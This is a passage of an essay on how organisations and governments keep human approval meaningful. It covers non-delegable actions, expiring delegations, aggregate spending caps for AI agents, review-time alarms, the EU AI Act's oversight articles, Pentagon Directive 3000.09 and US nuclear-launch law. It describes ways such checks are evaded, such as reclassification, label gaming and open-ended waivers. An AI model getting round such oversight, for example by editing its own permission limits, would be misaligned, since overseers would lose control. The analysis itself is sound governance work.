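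An organisation can keep a list of actions whose approval nobody may delegate. The list works best when each entry describes something an auditor can observe, such as a payment above 500,000 dollars or the deletion of the last backup. An entry such as "high-risk transactions" is easy to avoid by reclassification, because whoever classifies a transaction decides whether the entry applies. The list also takes up the approver's time. At half an hour each, the 220 large payments would take the finance director 110 hours a year, and every addition to the list would take more of the director's time.

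### Making authority run out

When delegated authority has an expiry date, it returns to the higher level unless somebody renews the delegation. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, American agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Waivers last at most a year, and officials must report them to the White House, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

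Renewal can easily become a habit, though. A national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the President extends it, and presidents have extended the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. A company with 40 delegations that each last three months would face 160 renewals a year. At half an hour each, they would take 80 hours, so a busy board would probably renew them all in one vote.

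A lapse can also cause a sudden delay. If department heads lose their authority overnight, all the requests they handled go back into the finance director's queue, and everyone affected would press for an emergency extension. Staggering the expiry dates would reduce that pressure and give each delegation a better chance of a proper review.

### Limiting the total

Splitting a bill in two gets around a per-bill limit but not a monthly one, because both halves count toward the month's total. A cumulative limit also forces someone senior to look at the total, so it mattered when Israel's military removed its daily limit on how many civilians could be put at risk in Gaza.

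A spending limit for AI agents has to cover all of them together. If each agent may spend 1,000 dollars a day without approval, increasing the number of agents from 50 to 250 raises the total they can spend from 50,000 to 250,000 dollars a day without any change to the rule. Emergency spending should also count towards the limit, or department heads will use the emergency category whenever they run short. If the limit is reached late in the day, routine purchases have to wait for more senior approval or the next day's allowance.

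### Who may change the rule

Organisations can also require that only someone at a higher level can lower the approval level. Department heads then can't raise their own limits, and an agent can't edit the file that lists its permissions. This helps against unnoticed drift, but not when the people at the top want looser rules. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, let colonels and Navy captains buy and test drones on their own authority, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape*. He wrote that the department's "major risk is risk-avoidance".

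A decision is harder to change when a legislature has to make it, unless the executive can find another route. The Pentagon wants Congress to approve a new command for drones and other robotic weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders wrote on November 30 that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo concerns the command's powers and does not mention strike approval, and existing powers may cover less than the Pentagon wants. Still, the example shows why a rule should specify what happens if the higher level does nothing.

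The drawback is that good changes have to wait too. If the manufacturer's board meets every three months, a limit that has clearly become too low may cause delays for most of a quarter. An emergency power to change the limit between meetings would solve this, but it would also become the easiest way to bypass the board.

### Alarms for careless approval

An organisation could have software call for an outside review when approvers start to refuse less or decide faster. The refusal rate is a useful warning only for frequent requests. If department heads normally refuse 30 of 1,000 requests a month and the number falls below 15, the drop is very unlikely to be chance. But only about two of the manufacturer's 220 large payments deserve refusal each year, so about five months in six should have no refusals.

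For rare requests, decision time is more useful. If the finance director's typical review falls from 20 minutes to four, a dozen payments are enough to show it. She can defeat this alarm by leaving the file open while she does something else. Reclassifying payments so that they skip her review can also defeat it, because those payments have no review time to measure. The software therefore also has to track the share of payments that are exempt from her review.

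A faster review may also be better, so the alarm should start an inquiry rather than remove anyone's authority. If the alarm automatically sent the department heads' requests back to an already busy finance director, she would have a new reason to hurry.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

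Article 14 requires oversight, which is usually weaker than approval. On its own, it would let a bank's software reject loan applications while a trained employee monitors it and can reverse its decisions, although EU data-protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions. It sets no minimum rank for the overseer and no minimum time for review. Even an employee who knows about automation bias may have too many cases to review each one carefully.

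One provision goes much further. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera to a watchlist, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is a large exemption, though. If lawmakers consider the second check disproportionate, EU or national law can drop it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could deprive someone of their liberty.

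None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU published a regulation delaying them on July 24, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed the changes in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Loosening the law therefore took about eight months of public procedure, far longer than a company needs to change a setting, but the amendment was still published nine days before the rules would have taken effect.

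### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. With senior officials' approval, it permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them.

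The directive does fix those officials' rank. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, though one of the under secretaries is different the second time. The weapon must be reviewed again if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. The armed services must also certify that operators are properly trained. But the senior officials approve a type of weapon, which may then carry out thousands of engagements.

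Several categories of weapon are exempt from this review. One is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massive attacks and target equipment rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, and Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption makes sense because an under secretary cannot help a crew when a missile is one minute away, but it covers some of the conditions in which human judgement is weakest.

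Weapons for which an operator chooses the target are also exempt as "semi-autonomous", so a developer in a hurry has a reason to use that label. The directive tries to prevent misuse of the label by requiring guidance under which officials document why a weapon is exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should also treat targeting software as a weapon system, because the software can fuse sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike. Otherwise, reviewers could examine a drone without examining the software that directs it.

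The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", and the directive gives no expiry date for such a waiver. Congress has since added a requirement to notify lawmakers of waivers, described in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. These notifications won't reveal the number of weapons that developers have classified as exempt.

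In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. This could be because nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one or because developers had designed and labelled their weapons to avoid it, and the absence of reviews doesn't show which.

Pressure to loosen the review is growing because developers can retrain a model before testers finish checking the last version. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that much of the review happens during development. This would shorten review delays without lowering the approver's rank, although advisers who spend years with a company may come to want its product to succeed.

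On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon had published no replacement by early December, so the 2023 text remains the current public version. Annual reviews could close loopholes as technology changes, but they also give officials regular chances to loosen the rule.

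A defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The defence secretary couldn't then drop the requirement on his own, but he could still decide how much judgement is appropriate.

### The law on nuclear use

In 2024 the House of Representatives voted to ban federal spending on autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. *Why Humans, Not AI, Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024), by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, describes how the compromise with the Senate replaced the proposed ban with a statement of policy. The final text, AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, became law that December. Under it, AI "should not compromise" the principle that carrying out a President's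 decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

A ban on spending would have let Congress block such a system directly, whereas the statement mostly gives critics something to cite. The statement also leaves room for advance authorisation. Eisenhower's instructions would arguably have complied with it, because the President had made the decision years earlier and human officers would have carried it out.

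A stricter bill from March 2026 would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). The bill, which hasn't become law, would create a real non-delegable action, but a President could still have only minutes to decide whether to launch, based on a warning that software had produced.

| Rule | Approver's rank | Time for the decision | Competence | Human role |
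|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not fixed, but overseers need authority | Not fixed | Required | Able to overrule and stop the system; two people must confirm some biometric matches |
| Directive 3000.09 | Fixed for approving a weapon, not for each attack | Not fixed | Training required | "Appropriate" judgement over the use of force |
| Section 1638 | Assumes that the President decides | Not fixed | Not mentioned | Positive action to carry out the decision |

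None of the three rules sets a minimum review time, so nominal approval can satisfy all of them. A legal minimum would be crude, because an expert may spot in seconds a mistake that a novice would miss after an hour. Lawmakers could more easily require organisations to record how long each review takes and give the figures to an outside auditor. Records of this kind revealed how quickly Cigna's doctors were signing denials.
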